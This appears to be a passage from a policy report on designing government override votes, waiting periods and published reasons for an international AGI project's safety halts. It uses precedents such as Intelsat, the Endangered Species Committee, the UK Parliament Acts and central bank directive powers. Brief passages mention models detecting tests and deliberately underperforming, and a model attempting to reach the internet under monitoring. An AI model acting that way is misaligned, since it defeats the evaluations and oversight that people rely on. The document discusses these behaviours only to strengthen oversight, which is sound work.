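In 1973, permanent rules replaced Intelsat's interim ones and capped the US at 40% of the votes. Substantive decisions by the board of governors now needed either two thirds of the votes by share or the support of all but three governors. With 40%, the US could block the first route alone, but the other governors could use the second if no more than two of them sided with the US. An AGI consortium might want a similar second route if members feared that the largest funder would keep the project halted for its own reasons, perhaps because its companies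 were quietly making progress outside the project. Forethought's plan limits what members may train outside it, but a government could cheat.

Intelsat also had a rule for disputes about which voting rule applied. Its chairman decided whether a question was substantive or procedural, and procedural questions needed only a simple majority. Overruling the chairman took two thirds of the votes. An AGI consortium will need a similar rule. Otherwise, governments without the supermajority for an override could call the restart a scheduling matter and pass it with a simple majority.

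Intelsat's members settled most decisions without a formal vote. This may mean the voting rules worked, because members knew which coalitions could win and bargained accordingly. It also left few hard cases to learn from, and none in which experts had warned that going ahead could be catastrophic.

### A five-of-seven override in practice

The United States has a supermajority override of an expert finding. The Endangered Species Act bars federal agencies from actions likely to jeopardize a protected species. If government wildlife experts find that an action is likely to do so, the agency can apply to the Endangered Species Committee for an exemption.

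The committee has seven votes, and an exemption takes five, as set out in the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Section 7. Interagency Cooperation*. Six votes belong to senior officials: the secretaries of the interior, agriculture and the army, the heads of the environmental and oceanic agencies, and the president's chief economic adviser. People whom the president appoints from the affected states share the seventh vote. Members must vote in person. The law requires five votes however many members attend, so an absence has the same effect as a vote against the exemption.

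The five members must also find that the project has no reasonable alternative, that its benefits clearly outweigh those of any alternative that spares the species, that it matters to the region or the nation, and that nobody has irreversibly committed resources in the meantime. The committee then sets measures to limit the harm. Exemptions are normally permanent, but a consortium could make its overrides expire.

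Congress created the committee because the Supreme Court had stopped the nearly finished Tellico Dam in Tennessee in 1978 to save the snail darter, a three-inch fish. The law's protection had been absolute. Less than five months after the ruling, Congress amended the law to add the exemption process, according to Mondaq's *God Squad Grants Endangered Species Exemption*.

In January 1979, all seven members of the committee voted to refuse the dam an exemption. Charles Schultze, the president's chief economic adviser, proposed the refusal. He observed that the dam's benefits did not clearly outweigh those of leaving the river to flow, according to the Department of the Interior's *Endangered Species Committee Completes Report on Grayrocks and Tellico* (1979). The same day, the committee exempted the Grayrocks Dam in Wyoming on conditions that its builders and opponents had already agreed to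 in a settlement, including limits on water use and a $7.5 million fund for whooping crane habitat.

The refusal lasted less than a year. Someone slipped a provision into a House spending bill requiring the dam's completion regardless of the Endangered Species Act or any other law. Members passed it by voice vote without debate, and most did not know it was there, according to *Tellico Dam* (1979) by the League of Conservation Voters, an environmental group that opposed the dam. A later motion to drop the provision failed by 156 votes to 258. The Senate accepted the provision, and President Carter signed the bill although his administration had opposed the exemption, according to the League's *Endangered Species* (1979). The Tennessee Valley Authority, which built the dam, closed its gates on 29 November 1979, according to TVA's *Telling the Story of Tellico*.

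Supporters of the Tellico Dam won none of the committee's seven votes, so they went to Congress, which could rewrite the rule by simple majority. In a consortium, members could get around a veto in the same way by amending the treaty or by passing a special decision to exempt one training run, so both should require at least as many votes as an override. Even then, national governments might find other ways around a veto.

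Members rarely used the committee after that. It considered one more case before 2026, a set of timber sales in Oregon in 1992 that could have hurt the northern spotted owl. It allowed some of them, but environmental groups sued and the exemptions were later withdrawn (Nilsen, *Trump's 'God Squad' chose oil drilling over endangered species in the Gulf*, 2026). Only one exemption took effect before 2026, according to KIOS's *U.S. exempts oil industry from protecting Gulf animals, for 'national security'* (2026). That must have been the one for Grayrocks, where the opponents had already settled.

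The five-vote threshold doesn't seem to explain this restraint, since the votes in 1979 were unanimous and a simple majority would have produced the same results. The four findings and the slow application process probably did more than the threshold to discourage applicants. Most agencies also have no reason to apply if they can change a project enough to satisfy the experts.

On 31 March 2026 the committee voted again and exempted all oil and gas activity in the Gulf of Mexico. The animals that lose protection include Rice's whale, of which only about 50 remain. All six federal officials voted for the exemption, with nobody in the seat for the affected states. They did not weigh the case in the usual way, because a separate clause of the law requires the committee to grant an exemption if the secretary of defense finds it necessary for national security. Secretary Pete Hegseth had made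 such a finding, and the members said they were obliged to vote for the exemption, according to Reuters' *Gulf Drillers Win Exemption From Species Law* (2026).

Nobody had used the national security clause before, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *Endangered Species Act 'God Squad' Exempts Offshore Oil and Gas Operations*. Hegseth argued that pending lawsuits threatened to halt drilling. Patrick Parenteau, a law professor who helped write the exemption process, told Nilsen that the clause was supposed to require an extremely serious problem, such as species protections that hampered active military operations in the Gulf. Earthjustice, an environmental law group, said in its complaint that Hegseth had offered no evidence of a real conflict between protecting species and producing oil.

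Courts have not settled who was right. By December 2026 a district court had dismissed three suits against the exemption because only appeals courts could hear them, and environmental groups had dropped their appeals-court petitions, according to Nossaman's *God Squad Litigation Update* (2026). In the remaining case, oil and gas interests dispute the committee's power to attach conditions to an exemption.

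A consortium that copied the five-of-seven rule might well be asked to copy the national security clause too, since its members may see AGI as a security project from the start. But if one government's defense minister could declare an override necessary, the number of votes in the main rule would not matter when governments most wanted to continue. Drafters who accept an emergency route should at least require as many votes as for an ordinary override, even if the process is faster.

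### How high should the threshold be?

A rough calculation shows the effect of requiring more votes to override a halt. Suppose nine governments vote independently. Each has a 90% chance of voting to override a mistaken halt and a 70% chance of voting to override a well-founded one, perhaps because it fears a rival or has spent a great deal of money. These percentages are invented, and different ones would change all the results, but they illustrate the trade-off between protecting well-founded halts and overturning mistaken ones.

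| Votes needed | Chance of overriding a well-founded halt | Chance that a mistaken halt stands |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 9 | 90% | 0.1% |
| 6 of 9 | 73% | 1% |
| 7 of 9 | 46% | 5% |
| 8 of 9 | 20% | 23% |
| 9 of 9 | 4% | 61% |

Here, raising the threshold from six votes to seven prevents many bad overrides and rarely leaves a mistaken halt in place. Raising it from eight to nine would leave most mistaken halts in place until the safety body changed its mind. Whether eight is better than seven depends on how much worse it is to override a good halt than to wait out a bad one. Someone who thinks a bad override could kill millions of people would choose eight or nine. Someone who thinks each month of delay gives a reckless competitor a better chance of winning would accept six, and might doubt that the 70% figure describes a mistake.

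The calculation also depends on governments being biased toward continuing. If each government independently judged halts correctly 80% of the time, even a simple majority would override a sound halt only about 2% of the time. A supermajority is worth its drawbacks because governments that have paid for a project are likely to err in the same direction.

A state that blocks an override has much less power than a leader who could halt the work at will. It can only prolong a halt that the safety body has ordered, and the safety body can lift that halt at any time without the state's consent. The usual objection to a high threshold is that it gives one cautious state control of the project. If an override needed all nine votes, New Zealand could keep a run stopped while every other member wanted to resume, and it could demand a larger share of the profits or an unrelated trade concession in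 return for its vote. But it could do so only while the safety body also thought the work was unsafe.

If a small minority blocks something the most powerful members want badly enough, though, those members may leave. Forethought recounts that some members of GATT, the earlier world trade agreement, balked at new commitments in the 1990s. The major players agreed to withdraw and sign a new treaty, which created the World Trade Organization, and the others had to follow or lose their benefits. A government with half of a project's data centers on its soil could make a similar threat. The highest threshold that holds in practice may therefore be lower than the highest one states would sign.

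A low threshold has the opposite problem, because it may let the largest funder decide alone. Counting states as well as shares mostly solves this in theory. If an override needed the votes of seven or eight of the nine founding states, the US would have to persuade a large majority of its partners, however much it had paid. The US might refuse to join on those terms. Forethought gave the US a simple majority of votes on ordinary decisions because it doubted that the US would accept less. But a founders' test that applied only to overrides would be a much smaller concession, since the US would keep control of budgets, contractors and most daily decisions.

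Blocs are harder to deal with than either of these. European countries negotiated as one in the Intelsat talks to gain bargaining power, but the British successfully pushed for European members to be free to vote separately once the organization was running. The founders of an AGI project would have less freedom to do so. Several depend on American military protection, and a government that thinks a halt is wise may still vote with the US. If the US and five allies always vote together in the calculation above, while the other three states decide for themselves, the chance of overriding a well-founded halt with an eight-vote threshold rises from 20% to 55%. If all nine vote together, it is 70% at any threshold, including unanimity.

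The Endangered Species Committee has a similar weakness. Its requirement of five votes out of seven means less because six of the members are federal officials who work for the same president. In both 1979 and 2026, those six voted unanimously for what the administration at the time wanted.

One response is to let each bloc block an override. The Seabed Authority's council divides its members into chambers, such as the largest investors in deep-sea mining and the largest consumers of the minerals, and substantive decisions need a majority in each chamber as well as two thirds overall. In an AGI consortium, the chip supply states could form one chamber and later members another. The US and its closest intelligence partners could then never override a halt by themselves. The drawback is that each chamber is another group that can keep a mistaken halt in place. The chambers would also have to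 match the real alliances, because a chamber in which most members follow Washington would not limit US control over overrides.

A secret ballot might help, since a government could vote against its patron without admitting it. But it would conflict with any duty to publish reasons, and allies could probably guess how a small group had voted. A unanimous vote to override would reveal how every government voted.

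## What does a waiting period before an override achieve?

A waiting period keeps a halt in place until the period ends, even if every government votes to lift it. Without one, governments that vote as a bloc could meet any threshold and override the halt the next day.

Drafters who write "thirty days" into a treaty need to specify what happens when the thirty days are over. A waiting period sets the earliest date an override can take effect. An *objection deadline* sets the last date governments can object, after which the halt stands. An *expiry date* ends an override unless the governments renew it. Suppose the safety body halts a run on 1 March. With a thirty-day waiting period, the governments cannot restart the run before 31 March. With a thirty-day objection deadline, they must overrule the halt by 31 March. With a thirty-day expiry date, they could restart the run on 2 March but would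 have to vote again by 1 April.

### Delay instead of a veto

Until 1911 the House of Lords, the unelected upper chamber of the British Parliament, could veto legislation. It lost that power after blocking the government's budget of 1909, and it can now delay most bills but not stop them, according to the Institute for Government's *The Parliament Acts*.

To enact a bill without the Lords' consent, the elected House of Commons must pass it in two successive sessions of Parliament. The final vote in the second session must come at least a year after a specified early vote in the first. The Lords must receive the bill at least a month before each session ends. The text has to stay the same, apart from updates for the time that has passed and changes the Lords made. In practice the process takes at least 13 months.

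An AGI treaty could borrow the rule that the text must stay unchanged. The governments would then wait for permission to resume the same run that the safety body halted. If the project enlarged the run in the meantime, or gave the model internet access, the waiting period would start again.

The British rule is vaguer about when the Lords have rejected a bill for the second time. The Institute for Government finds this far from clear unless they vote the bill down, and the decision is made by the Speaker of the Commons, the chamber that wants the bill. A consortium could avoid such disputes by counting the waiting period from the date and time on the halt order.

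The Commons has passed only seven bills over the Lords' objection under this procedure since 1911. Three other times, it brought a bill back for a second session and the Lords agreed to it. The Commons can attach a list of amendments it would accept, so the delay leaves room for compromise. But the Lords see little merit in defeating a bill they know will come back. A safety body might reason the same way and stop ordering halts that the governments were sure to overrule in three months. It would have more cause to keep ordering them if it could use those months to gather evidence that might change some votes.

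The Lords kept a full veto over one kind of bill, a bill to extend a Parliament beyond its legal limit. Without that exception, a majority in the Commons could postpone the election that might remove it. A consortium could likewise let governments overrule most halts after a wait, but never a few of them, such as a halt on publishing the model weights.

The length of the delay proved easier to change than the principle. The Labour government elected in 1945 feared that the Lords would reject its plan to nationalize the iron and steel industry. According to UK Parliament's *Parliament Act 1949*, the Commons passed a bill in 1947 to cut the delay from two years to one. It became law in December 1949 under the 1911 procedure, so the government had to wait out the old delay to get the shorter one. Governments that want to shorten the waiting period in an AGI treaty should also have to wait out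 the existing one. Otherwise, they could change the rule during a dispute and apply it to the halt they were arguing about.

### Deadlines for objecting

The European Central Bank (ECB) supervises the euro area's most important banks. Its Supervisory Board prepares the decisions, and its highest body, the Governing Council, adopts them by not objecting before a deadline. *Decision (EU) 2015/716 of the European Central Bank* (2015) gives Council members up to five working days to consider a draft in writing, so that the Council can agree on any objection, with a written explanation, within ten working days.

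The Council can object to a draft decision but in principle cannot rewrite it, according to the Croatian National Bank's *How are supervisory decisions adopted under the Single Supervisory Mechanism* (2020). After an objection, the Supervisory Board submits a new draft. This rule would suit a safety veto. Governments that could edit a halt might keep it in name but delete the one condition the project found hard to meet. If they could only send it back, the safety body would decide how to respond.

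A much shorter deadline applies when a bank is failing. The EU's Single Resolution Board draws up a scheme to restructure the bank or wind it up, and the scheme can take effect only if neither the European Commission nor the Council of the EU objects within 24 hours. If the Commission thinks the scheme fails the public interest test, it has 12 hours to propose that the Council object, and ministers decide by simple majority. If the Commission objects to other parts of the scheme, the Board has eight hours to modify it, according to the consolidated regulation on EUR-Lex.

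If the Council finds that the scheme is not in the public interest, national authorities wind up the bank under their own insolvency law. An AGI treaty could similarly attach a fallback to an override, so that a run the safety body wanted stopped would resume only with extra monitoring or less computing power.

Twenty-four hours would be far too short for officials who first heard of the problem when the deadline started. The bank supervisors must warn the Resolution Board when they intervene early at a struggling bank, and the Board can begin preparing while the bank is still open. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends something similar for an AGI project. Technical teams would have to report a dangerous capability well before it reached the level that requires a pause, giving leaders time to think before anyone ordered a halt.

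A deadline also gives governments a reason to object in the first days after a halt, when they know least about what the model did. A government that might lose its right to overrule the halt would probably object just to keep that right. Drafters could instead give governments ten working days to give notice that they might overrule the halt, but let no override take effect until day 60. A government that gave notice would lose nothing by changing its mind, and the safety body would know early whether to expect opposition.

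### Overrides that expire

The ECB's rules on bank licences show how a consortium could make its overrides temporary. When the ECB intends to withdraw a bank's licence, the national authorities may object that withdrawal would damage financial stability or hinder an orderly rescue. Under the ECB's *Legal Framework for Banking Supervision Volume 1*, they must explain the harm in detail, and the ECB then holds off for a period that both sides agree on. The ECB may extend the period if it sees enough progress. If it finds, in a reasoned decision, that the national authorities have not taken the necessary steps, the withdrawal takes effect immediately.

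A safety veto is more useful if the overruled body keeps some control over what happens next. Suppose governments resume a run for 60 days and promise to install better monitoring. If nobody has installed it by day 20, the safety body could reinstate the halt without a new vote.

Under a simpler rule, the override would lapse unless the governments renewed it by the original majority. Suppose an override in the nine-state project needs seven votes and gets exactly seven. If each of those seven governments is 90% likely to vote the same way at the renewal, and the two opponents still vote against it, the override has a 48% chance of surviving. The 90% figure is invented, and allied governments would not decide independently, but renewal would let any one of the seven end the override by changing its vote. Without an expiry date, that government would need six others to reinstate the halt.

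When an override expires, the effects it had while in force remain. An expiry date therefore works better for internal deployment, which the project can switch off, than for a release of the weights, where all the protection has to come before the override takes effect.

### What the time can buy

The most obvious use of the waiting period is to evaluate the model again, since a halt may rest on one alarming result caused by a faulty test. Repeating the same test would settle little. Hastings-Woodhouse cites evidence that models can tell when they are being tested, and such a model may deliberately underperform. The second team should therefore use different methods. Hastings-Woodhouse also wants tests for capabilities that could cause large-scale damage, such as guiding an amateur through every step of making and using a biological weapon, and expects them to be expensive. A project that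 began designing such a test only after the halt could easily use up 90 days.

The people who check the halt should not answer to those who ordered it or to the managers who want it lifted. At the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a panel of three reviews technical dissent by staff. Ideally, its members have expertise in the matter and come from outside the dissenter's chain of command. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a similar process for staff who think the project is unsafe. A similar panel could examine a disputed halt and give the governments its findings before they vote.

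Whether governments would also cool off is harder to predict. An override vote the morning after a halt might rest on a rumor that a rival is about to overtake the project, and three months would give intelligence agencies a chance to correct it. But three months of idle machines and bad headlines could just as easily make ministers angrier. In the British cases, the Lords and the Commons sometimes settled, which gives some support to the hopeful view, but neither was worried about a foreign rival.

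A waiting period would also give national legislatures time to learn of a halt and to question ministers or threaten to withhold money before an override. Ministers might prefer their parliaments to know as little about an override as the US House knew about the Tellico Dam provision. A government could avoid scrutiny by letting the 90 days run over the summer, when legislatures may not be sitting, so the treaty might require a minimum number of sitting days within the period, much as the Lords must have a month with a bill before the session ends.

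Governments could use the same months to negotiate with the rival. *Coordinated Pausing* (2023) proposed that when a company's model fails a safety evaluation, the company pauses, other developers learn of the dangerous capability, and they pause related work too until adequate precautions are in place. A consortium could offer a rival state similar terms and show it the evidence behind the halt. Ninety days is probably enough time to exchange evidence but not to build a system for checking that both sides have stopped. The treaty could extend the waiting period automatically while the rival also paused and allowed inspections, since the project would then lose little ground by waiting.

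### How much of a lead the wait uses up

A rival may keep working while an AGI project is halted, whereas when the Lords hold up a bill, the old law stays in force and no rival parliament gains. How much this difference matters depends on the size of the project's lead and the speed of progress.

Suppose the length of task AI models can complete, measured by how long a skilled person needs for it, doubles every four months. The project is four months ahead of its rival, so its best model can handle 40-hour tasks when the rival's can handle 20-hour ones. The safety body then halts the project's work, and the governments have to wait 90 days before they can override the veto. Over a waiting period *w* with doubling time *d*, the rival's task length grows by a factor of 2^(*w*/*d*), here about 1.67. At the end of the wait, the rival's model can handle 33-hour tasks, and the project has one month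 of its lead left.

| Waiting period | Share of a four-month lead used | Rival's growth, doubling every 3 months | Every 4 months | Every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 11% | 11% | 8% | 5% |
| 30 days | 25% | 26% | 19% | 10% |
| 90 days | 74% | 98% | 67% | 34% |

A wait of 13 months, the minimum for a British bill, would be far too long for an AGI project in a close race. If the length of the tasks a rival's AI can complete doubled every four months, it would grow more than ninefold during the wait.

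The table makes a waiting period look worse than it would usually be. It is based on the assumption that the halt stops all the project's work, whereas a halt on one run might leave the engineers free to do other research. It also includes time that the governments would have lost anyway. If nine governments needed 30 days to study the halt, consult each other and vote, a 90-day rule would add only 60 days. If the second evaluation led the safety body to lift the halt on day 40, the rest of the period would cause no delay.

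But the waits from several halts in one year would add up, and two 60-day waits would use the whole four-month lead. A treaty could cap the total waiting days per year, but once the safety body had used them up, the governments could overrule its next halt immediately, however serious the danger.

Progress might also speed up once AI systems do much of the research. If the doubling time fell to one month, the rival's task length would grow almost eightfold during a 90-day wait. Both advocates and opponents of a short wait would cite that figure, the opponents because faster progress would give a project that wrongly resumed a dangerous run less time to notice its mistake.

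A project with a longer lead can wait longer with less risk of being overtaken. Forethought wants the international project to fund training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen, partly to secure such a lead. It also concedes that an international project might be more bureaucratic than an American one and fall behind its competitors. If the waiting period shrank automatically with the lead, governments that wanted an override would have a reason to underestimate the lead, and their own intelligence agencies would supply much of the estimate.

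### Emergencies

A halt must take effect immediately and should stay in force during an appeal. Hastings-Woodhouse, who would let any member of staff stop a run at once, regards the idea that an AI system could improve itself far beyond human ability within hours or even minutes as speculative but not refuted. If a government could suspend the halt by filing an objection, the run would continue through the hours when stopping it mattered most.

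The waiting period need not be long just to get the news to governments. In 1959 the US set up a system to send critical intelligence to its top officials. Hastings-Woodhouse reports that in its first year the system cut the time these messages took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. The State Department still runs drills that aim for delivery in under ten minutes. She suggests a similar system for warnings about dangerous AI capabilities, and a consortium could use one to alert every member at the same time.

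A government might also have a good reason not to wait. The safety body might halt all internal use of a model that is defending power grids against a cyberattack, and waiting even a week could do more damage than the model would. A narrow exception for that use would solve the problem while keeping all other internal use halted.

Governments will probably ask for a broader exception, such as a power to cut the waiting period from 90 days to seven in an emergency. If the governments that want the override also decide what counts as an emergency, this power would be as easy to abuse as the national security exception for Gulf oil drilling. In a race, a government could truthfully say of every halt that waiting 90 days would use up most of the lead, so the exception would become the ordinary procedure. A government could also stall for two months, refuse to pay for a second evaluation, and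 then argue that no time was left for one.

The EU's rules on failing banks have a better-designed exception. The Commission normally decides whether using the common rescue fund complies with single market rules. In exceptional circumstances the Council can decide instead, but only unanimously and within seven days of an application. If it misses that deadline, the decision goes back to the Commission, according to EUR-Lex. This lets governments act fast, but only with more votes than usual.

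An AGI treaty could require seven of nine votes for an override that takes effect after 90 days, and eight or nine for an emergency override that takes effect after seven days. The emergency override could also expire on day 90, when the governments would have to win the ordinary vote with the second evaluation available. A government that invented an emergency would then gain at most 83 days. Some large training runs could still finish in that time, so an emergency override should not permit a release of the weights, which no later vote could reverse.

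## What does a duty to publish reasons achieve?

A duty to publish reasons makes a government explain an override in writing, ideally alongside the safety body's account of the danger. A waiting period alone doesn't require any explanation. The government can still resume the work, but a named minister has to sign the decision, and if the work goes wrong the public will know who overrode which warning.

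A duty to publish reasons exposes a minister to a political penalty, which depends on who reads the reasons and what they can do in response. The minister has little to fear if nobody reads them or if voters already wanted the override.

Some central banks have operated under rules of this kind for decades. Like a safety body's experts, central bankers often want to slow down when politicians want to speed up, and the harm from going too fast, which for them is inflation, tends to appear later. But an interest rate decision is much easier to reverse than the release of a dangerous model, because the bank can change the rate again at its next meeting.

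### Australia: both sides in writing

Section 11 of Australia's *Reserve Bank Act 1959* covers disputes between the government and the boards that set interest rates and payments policy. The Treasurer (the finance minister) and the board must try to agree. If they fail, the board must immediately give the Treasurer a written statement. The Treasurer may then recommend an order to the Governor-General, who acts on ministers' advice and can set the policy the bank must follow. The Treasurer must also tell the board that the government accepts responsibility for the policy. Within 15 sitting days, the Treasurer must lay the order, the government's statement and the board's statement before both houses of Parliament.

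The sequence is worth copying because the board writes before the government decides. Ministers cannot claim later that nobody warned them, and the board cannot strengthen its warning with hindsight. However, the government has the advantage of writing its own statement after reading the board's, and the board gets no formal reply.

This timing would suit an AGI project badly, because the order binds the bank as soon as the government issues it, but Parliament may not see the reasons until much later. If a house met for eight days in every four weeks, 15 sitting days would take more than seven weeks, and a training run could finish in that time. An AGI treaty could instead provide that an override takes effect only once the governments have published their reasons, though slow drafting would then prolong the halt.

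A consortium would also have to decide who signs the published reasons. Australian voters have only one government to blame, but if nine governments issued a joint statement, each could tell its own voters that the others had insisted on the override. Requiring a separate signed statement from every government that votes for the override would make this harder.

### Canada: a directive after the Coyne affair

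Canada adopted its clause after a dispute between the government and James Coyne, the governor of the Bank of Canada. *Don't Take It for Granted* (Ambler, Kronick and Koeppl, 2025), a paper for the C.D. Howe Institute, recounts that Coyne criticized the government in speeches, while the government attacked his monetary policy as too restrictive. In May 1961 the government introduced a bill declaring his post vacant. The House of Commons passed it, the Senate rejected it, and Coyne then resigned. His successor, Louis Rasminsky, would take the job only if the government clarified who had ultimate responsibility for monetary policy. Parliament did so in 1967 by giving the finance minister the power to direct the bank.

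The fight over Coyne's job did not settle whether his policy was wrong. Siklos (2010), in *Revisiting the Coyne Affair*, reconstructed the data officials had at the time and judged the case against Coyne "not proven", although he found that policy was briefly too tight.

If members of an AGI consortium could dismiss the head of the safety body during a halt and appoint someone willing to lift it, they would never have to publish reasons for an override. The treaty could close this loophole by treating such a dismissal as an override, with the same voting threshold and duty to publish reasons.

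Section 14 of the *Bank of Canada Act* (1985) requires the minister to consult the governor and get the cabinet's approval before issuing a directive. The directive must be in writing, in specific terms and for a specified period. The government must publish it at once in the official gazette and lay it before Parliament within 15 days, or soon after Parliament returns if it is not sitting. Ambler and colleagues write that the government would also have to publish its rationale, but the Act requires it to publish only the directive, not its rationale or the governor's side.

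The governor could also object by resigning. According to Ambler and colleagues, a 1992 review recommended keeping the power on the understanding that the governor would resign immediately if it were used. The public can grasp a resignation more easily than a technical report, but in an AGI project it would remove the most senior safety official just as the disputed run restarted. The Australian procedure lets officials record their objection and stay in their posts to watch what happens.

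The Canadian wording is better on scope. An override "in specific terms" could be limited to one named run, with a stated amount of computing power and an end date. Without such a limit, governments could publish reasons once and rely on them for everything the project did afterwards.

### Why neither government has used its power

No Australian government had used section 11 by the time Parliament debated it in 2024, and no Canadian minister has ever issued a directive, according to the R Street Institute's *Central Bank Independence*. The obvious explanation is deterrence. Ian Macfarlane, who ran Australia's central bank from 1996 to 2006, told a Senate committee that the process was so politically demanding that governments would use it only in extreme circumstances. The government and the bank had similarly argued in a 1996 joint statement that the difficulty of the procedure reinforced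 the bank's independence. Both passages appear in the Parliament of Australia's *Coalition Senators' Dissenting Report*, in which the senators wanted to keep section 11 and quoted mostly people who agreed with them.

A less comfortable explanation is that the banks give way before ministers have to publish anything. A 2023 independent review of the Australian bank raised the concern that a government could undermine the bank's decisions by threatening to use the power. A successful threat would look the same as a duty to publish that deterred ministers, because ministers issue no order in either case.

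The Australian debate did not produce a documented case of the bank giving way, which is some evidence that it never did. But any concession would probably have been made in private, and neither side would have had much reason to reveal it. Macfarlane recalled that senior officials at the bank talked about section 11 a lot. He took this as evidence that the clause was useful, and it may have been. But the officials might also have talked about it because they were careful never to provoke its use.

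Canada offers an indirect test. If a central bank were yielding to ministers, its policy should shift around elections and budgets. Ambler and colleagues cite a 2010 study by Alpanda and Honig that ranks central banks by how much their policy varies over these cycles. Canada ranked near the middle, closer to the top than in rankings based on the law alone. This is mild evidence that its central bank does not regularly yield to ministers, though it cannot isolate the effect of the directive power.

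There may also have been few serious disputes. The Australian Treasurer appoints the bank's governor and outside board members, the head of the Treasury sits on the board, and the bank has long aimed for inflation of 2 to 3%. Macfarlane thought section 11 would matter in a major conflict that might arise once or twice a century. If such conflicts occur at random at that rate, the chance of none in 65 years is between 27% and 52%, even if the duty to publish deters nobody.

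An AGI project would probably not have such a quiet record. If pauses were as frequent as Hastings-Woodhouse expects, the governments would have many occasions to override the safety body or pressure it privately. The treaty could require the safety body to log every contact from a government about a pending halt, and every halt it drafted and then dropped, to help outsiders tell deterrence from private pressure.

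### The attempt to repeal section 11

The 2023 review recommended abolishing the Australian power, and the government introduced a bill to do so that November. Gordon de Brouwer, one of the reviewers, told the Senate committee that no government had ever used the power, that comparable countries had nothing like it, and that a direct confrontation between ministers and the central bank was unhealthy. Parliament could still change the bank's policy by passing a law.

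Richard Denniss of the Australia Institute, a think tank, argued against repeal, saying that without a transparent process senior ministers might privately press board members to avoid unwelcome decisions. His institute added that voters could learn from the published statements whom to blame or praise, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Views on the bill*. Another critic of repeal, the former Treasurer Peter Costello, pointed out that a Parliament legislating in a crisis might restore the override without the duty to table both sides' positions.

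Denniss and the reviewers both worried that ministers would influence the bank without taking responsibility. They disagreed about whether a formal override gives ministers a threat to use in private or makes private threats less useful. The United States, which has no such override, gives Denniss some support. Ambler and colleagues note that President Trump has tried to fire the head of the Federal Reserve and some of its governors. But the two countries differ in too many ways for the comparison to be strong evidence.

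The bill struggled to win support in the Senate. Jim Chalmers, the Treasurer, said in September 2024 that he had offered the opposition an amendment to keep section 11 with a narrower focus (Australian Treasury, 2024). Later that month the Greens refused to support the bill until interest rates fell, and said Chalmers should use his power if the bank would not cut them. *Greens won't support RBA reforms until Labor tells the bank to cut rates* (Australian Greens, 2024) puts the saving from a quarter-point cut at about $100 a month for a household with an average recent mortgage. The government refused the Greens' demand, and the finance minister called the idea "just crazy" (InDaily, *Labor rejects demand to force RBA interest rate cut*, 2024). In November the government made a deal with the Greens, and the bill passed with the override still in place (InDaily Queensland, *Reserve Bank dual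 boards finally get green light*, 2024).

The Greens expected to gain votes by demanding an override. If Chalmers had agreed, he could have used his published reasons as campaign material. An AGI project might face the same problem if voters were impatient for new medicines or afraid of a foreign rival. The duty to publish would protect a halt better when the public already distrusted the project than when the override was popular.

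Drafters can partly make up for this by requiring that the reasons go to people with the power to act on them. If overrides expire unless the governments renew them, the governments can use a statement published on day one as evidence when they vote on renewal on day 60. A minister who voted yes because a colleague promised better monitoring could check whether the project had installed it.

### A duty to answer without a halt

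The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board oversees the US Energy Department's nuclear weapons sites. The department must give the board access and respond to its recommendations, but it may reject them, as Hastings-Woodhouse explains. Because the board only makes recommendations, work need not stop while the two sides argue, and a slow answer does the department little harm. A consortium would have a strong incentive to answer quickly if a safety veto halted work until it did.

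The board's membership rules should make it harder for an energy secretary who rejects a recommendation to dismiss the board as partisan or unqualified. The board has up to five members, all respected experts in nuclear safety, and no more than three may belong to the same political party. The National Academy of Sciences keeps a list of qualified candidates to help the president choose.

AI safety bodies would start with less authority, because AI researchers disagree about who counts as an expert in catastrophic risk. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a survey of 111 AI experts, most of whom had not heard of basic concepts in the field. A government wanting to overrule a halt could probably find a distinguished computer scientist to call the danger exaggerated, and most readers could not tell which expert to believe.

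Nuclear regulators also have numerical limits. According to Hastings-Woodhouse, US reactor designers must show that they expect a large-scale core meltdown less than once in 10,000 years. If a minister approved a reactor that missed this target, a journalist could spot the problem without understanding reactor physics. AI has no accepted equivalent, so a government could call the remaining risk "acceptable" without explaining further. Hastings-Woodhouse wants the board to set risk limits and a separate team to estimate the probability of catastrophe at each checkpoint. The governments would then have to say whether they disputed the estimate or were knowingly accepting a risk above the limit.

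### Reasons that someone can check

A bare duty to give reasons is easy to satisfy, as the US defense secretary's finding on Gulf oil drilling suggests. The euro-area rule is stricter, since anyone objecting to the withdrawal of a bank's licence must explain in detail the harm it would cause. An AGI treaty could require governments that override a veto to answer each of the safety body's reasons and to state the chance of disaster they accept. The safety body could then have a few days to publish a reply.

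The safety body's statement should include any dissent among its members. During the Manhattan Project, four physicists advised the committee that considered using the atomic bomb against Japan. Many project scientists disagreed with their consensus and objected separately in the Franck Report and the Szilard Petition. An official statement that reported only the consensus would have hidden that split. Publishing dissent could hurt a safety body, since governments would quote any member who had voted against a halt. But governments would probably learn of the disagreement anyway.

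Governments should also make predictions that other people can test, because a good outcome is weak evidence that an override was wise. Suppose the safety body puts the chance of catastrophe from resuming a run at 20%, the governments put it at 1%, and no catastrophe follows. An observer who had thought the two estimates equally likely to be right should give the safety body's estimate a 45% chance of being right. After three such runs, that chance would still be 35%, but most politicians would be citing the three successes as proof that the experts worry too much.

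Readers can judge published reasons better when those reasons include a testable prediction. If the governments write that the monitoring software will catch every attempt by the model to reach the internet, an auditor can later check the logs. If the software missed two attempts out of ten, the reasons were wrong, even if neither attempt did any harm. The governments should then have to justify the override again or let the halt resume.

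### When the reasons are secret

Much of the evidence in an AGI project would be too sensitive to publish. The safety body might halt a run because the model has produced a method for making a new pathogen, and the governments might want to resume it because a spy has reported a rival's progress. Publishing either reason in full could do serious damage, but if governments can withhold anything they call secret, the duty to publish is worthless.

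At a minimum, governments could publish a notice giving the date, the halt and the governments that overruled it. The notice would prompt questions in parliaments and prevent overrides that nobody outside the project knew about. Rivals would also learn from it that the project had reached something alarming and was continuing, which might make them hurry. Governments would cite this danger to keep even the notice secret, so the treaty should limit any delay in publication to a short period and put someone other than those governments in charge of it.

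Canada's central bank has a rule for a similar problem. If the governor believes that financial markets are under severe and unusual stress, the bank may buy assets it normally could not. It must publish a notice that the governor has formed this opinion, but only once the governor thinks publication will not materially add to the stress. The people who vote for an AGI override should not decide when to publish. The safety body could decide instead, perhaps after hearing from the members' intelligence agencies.

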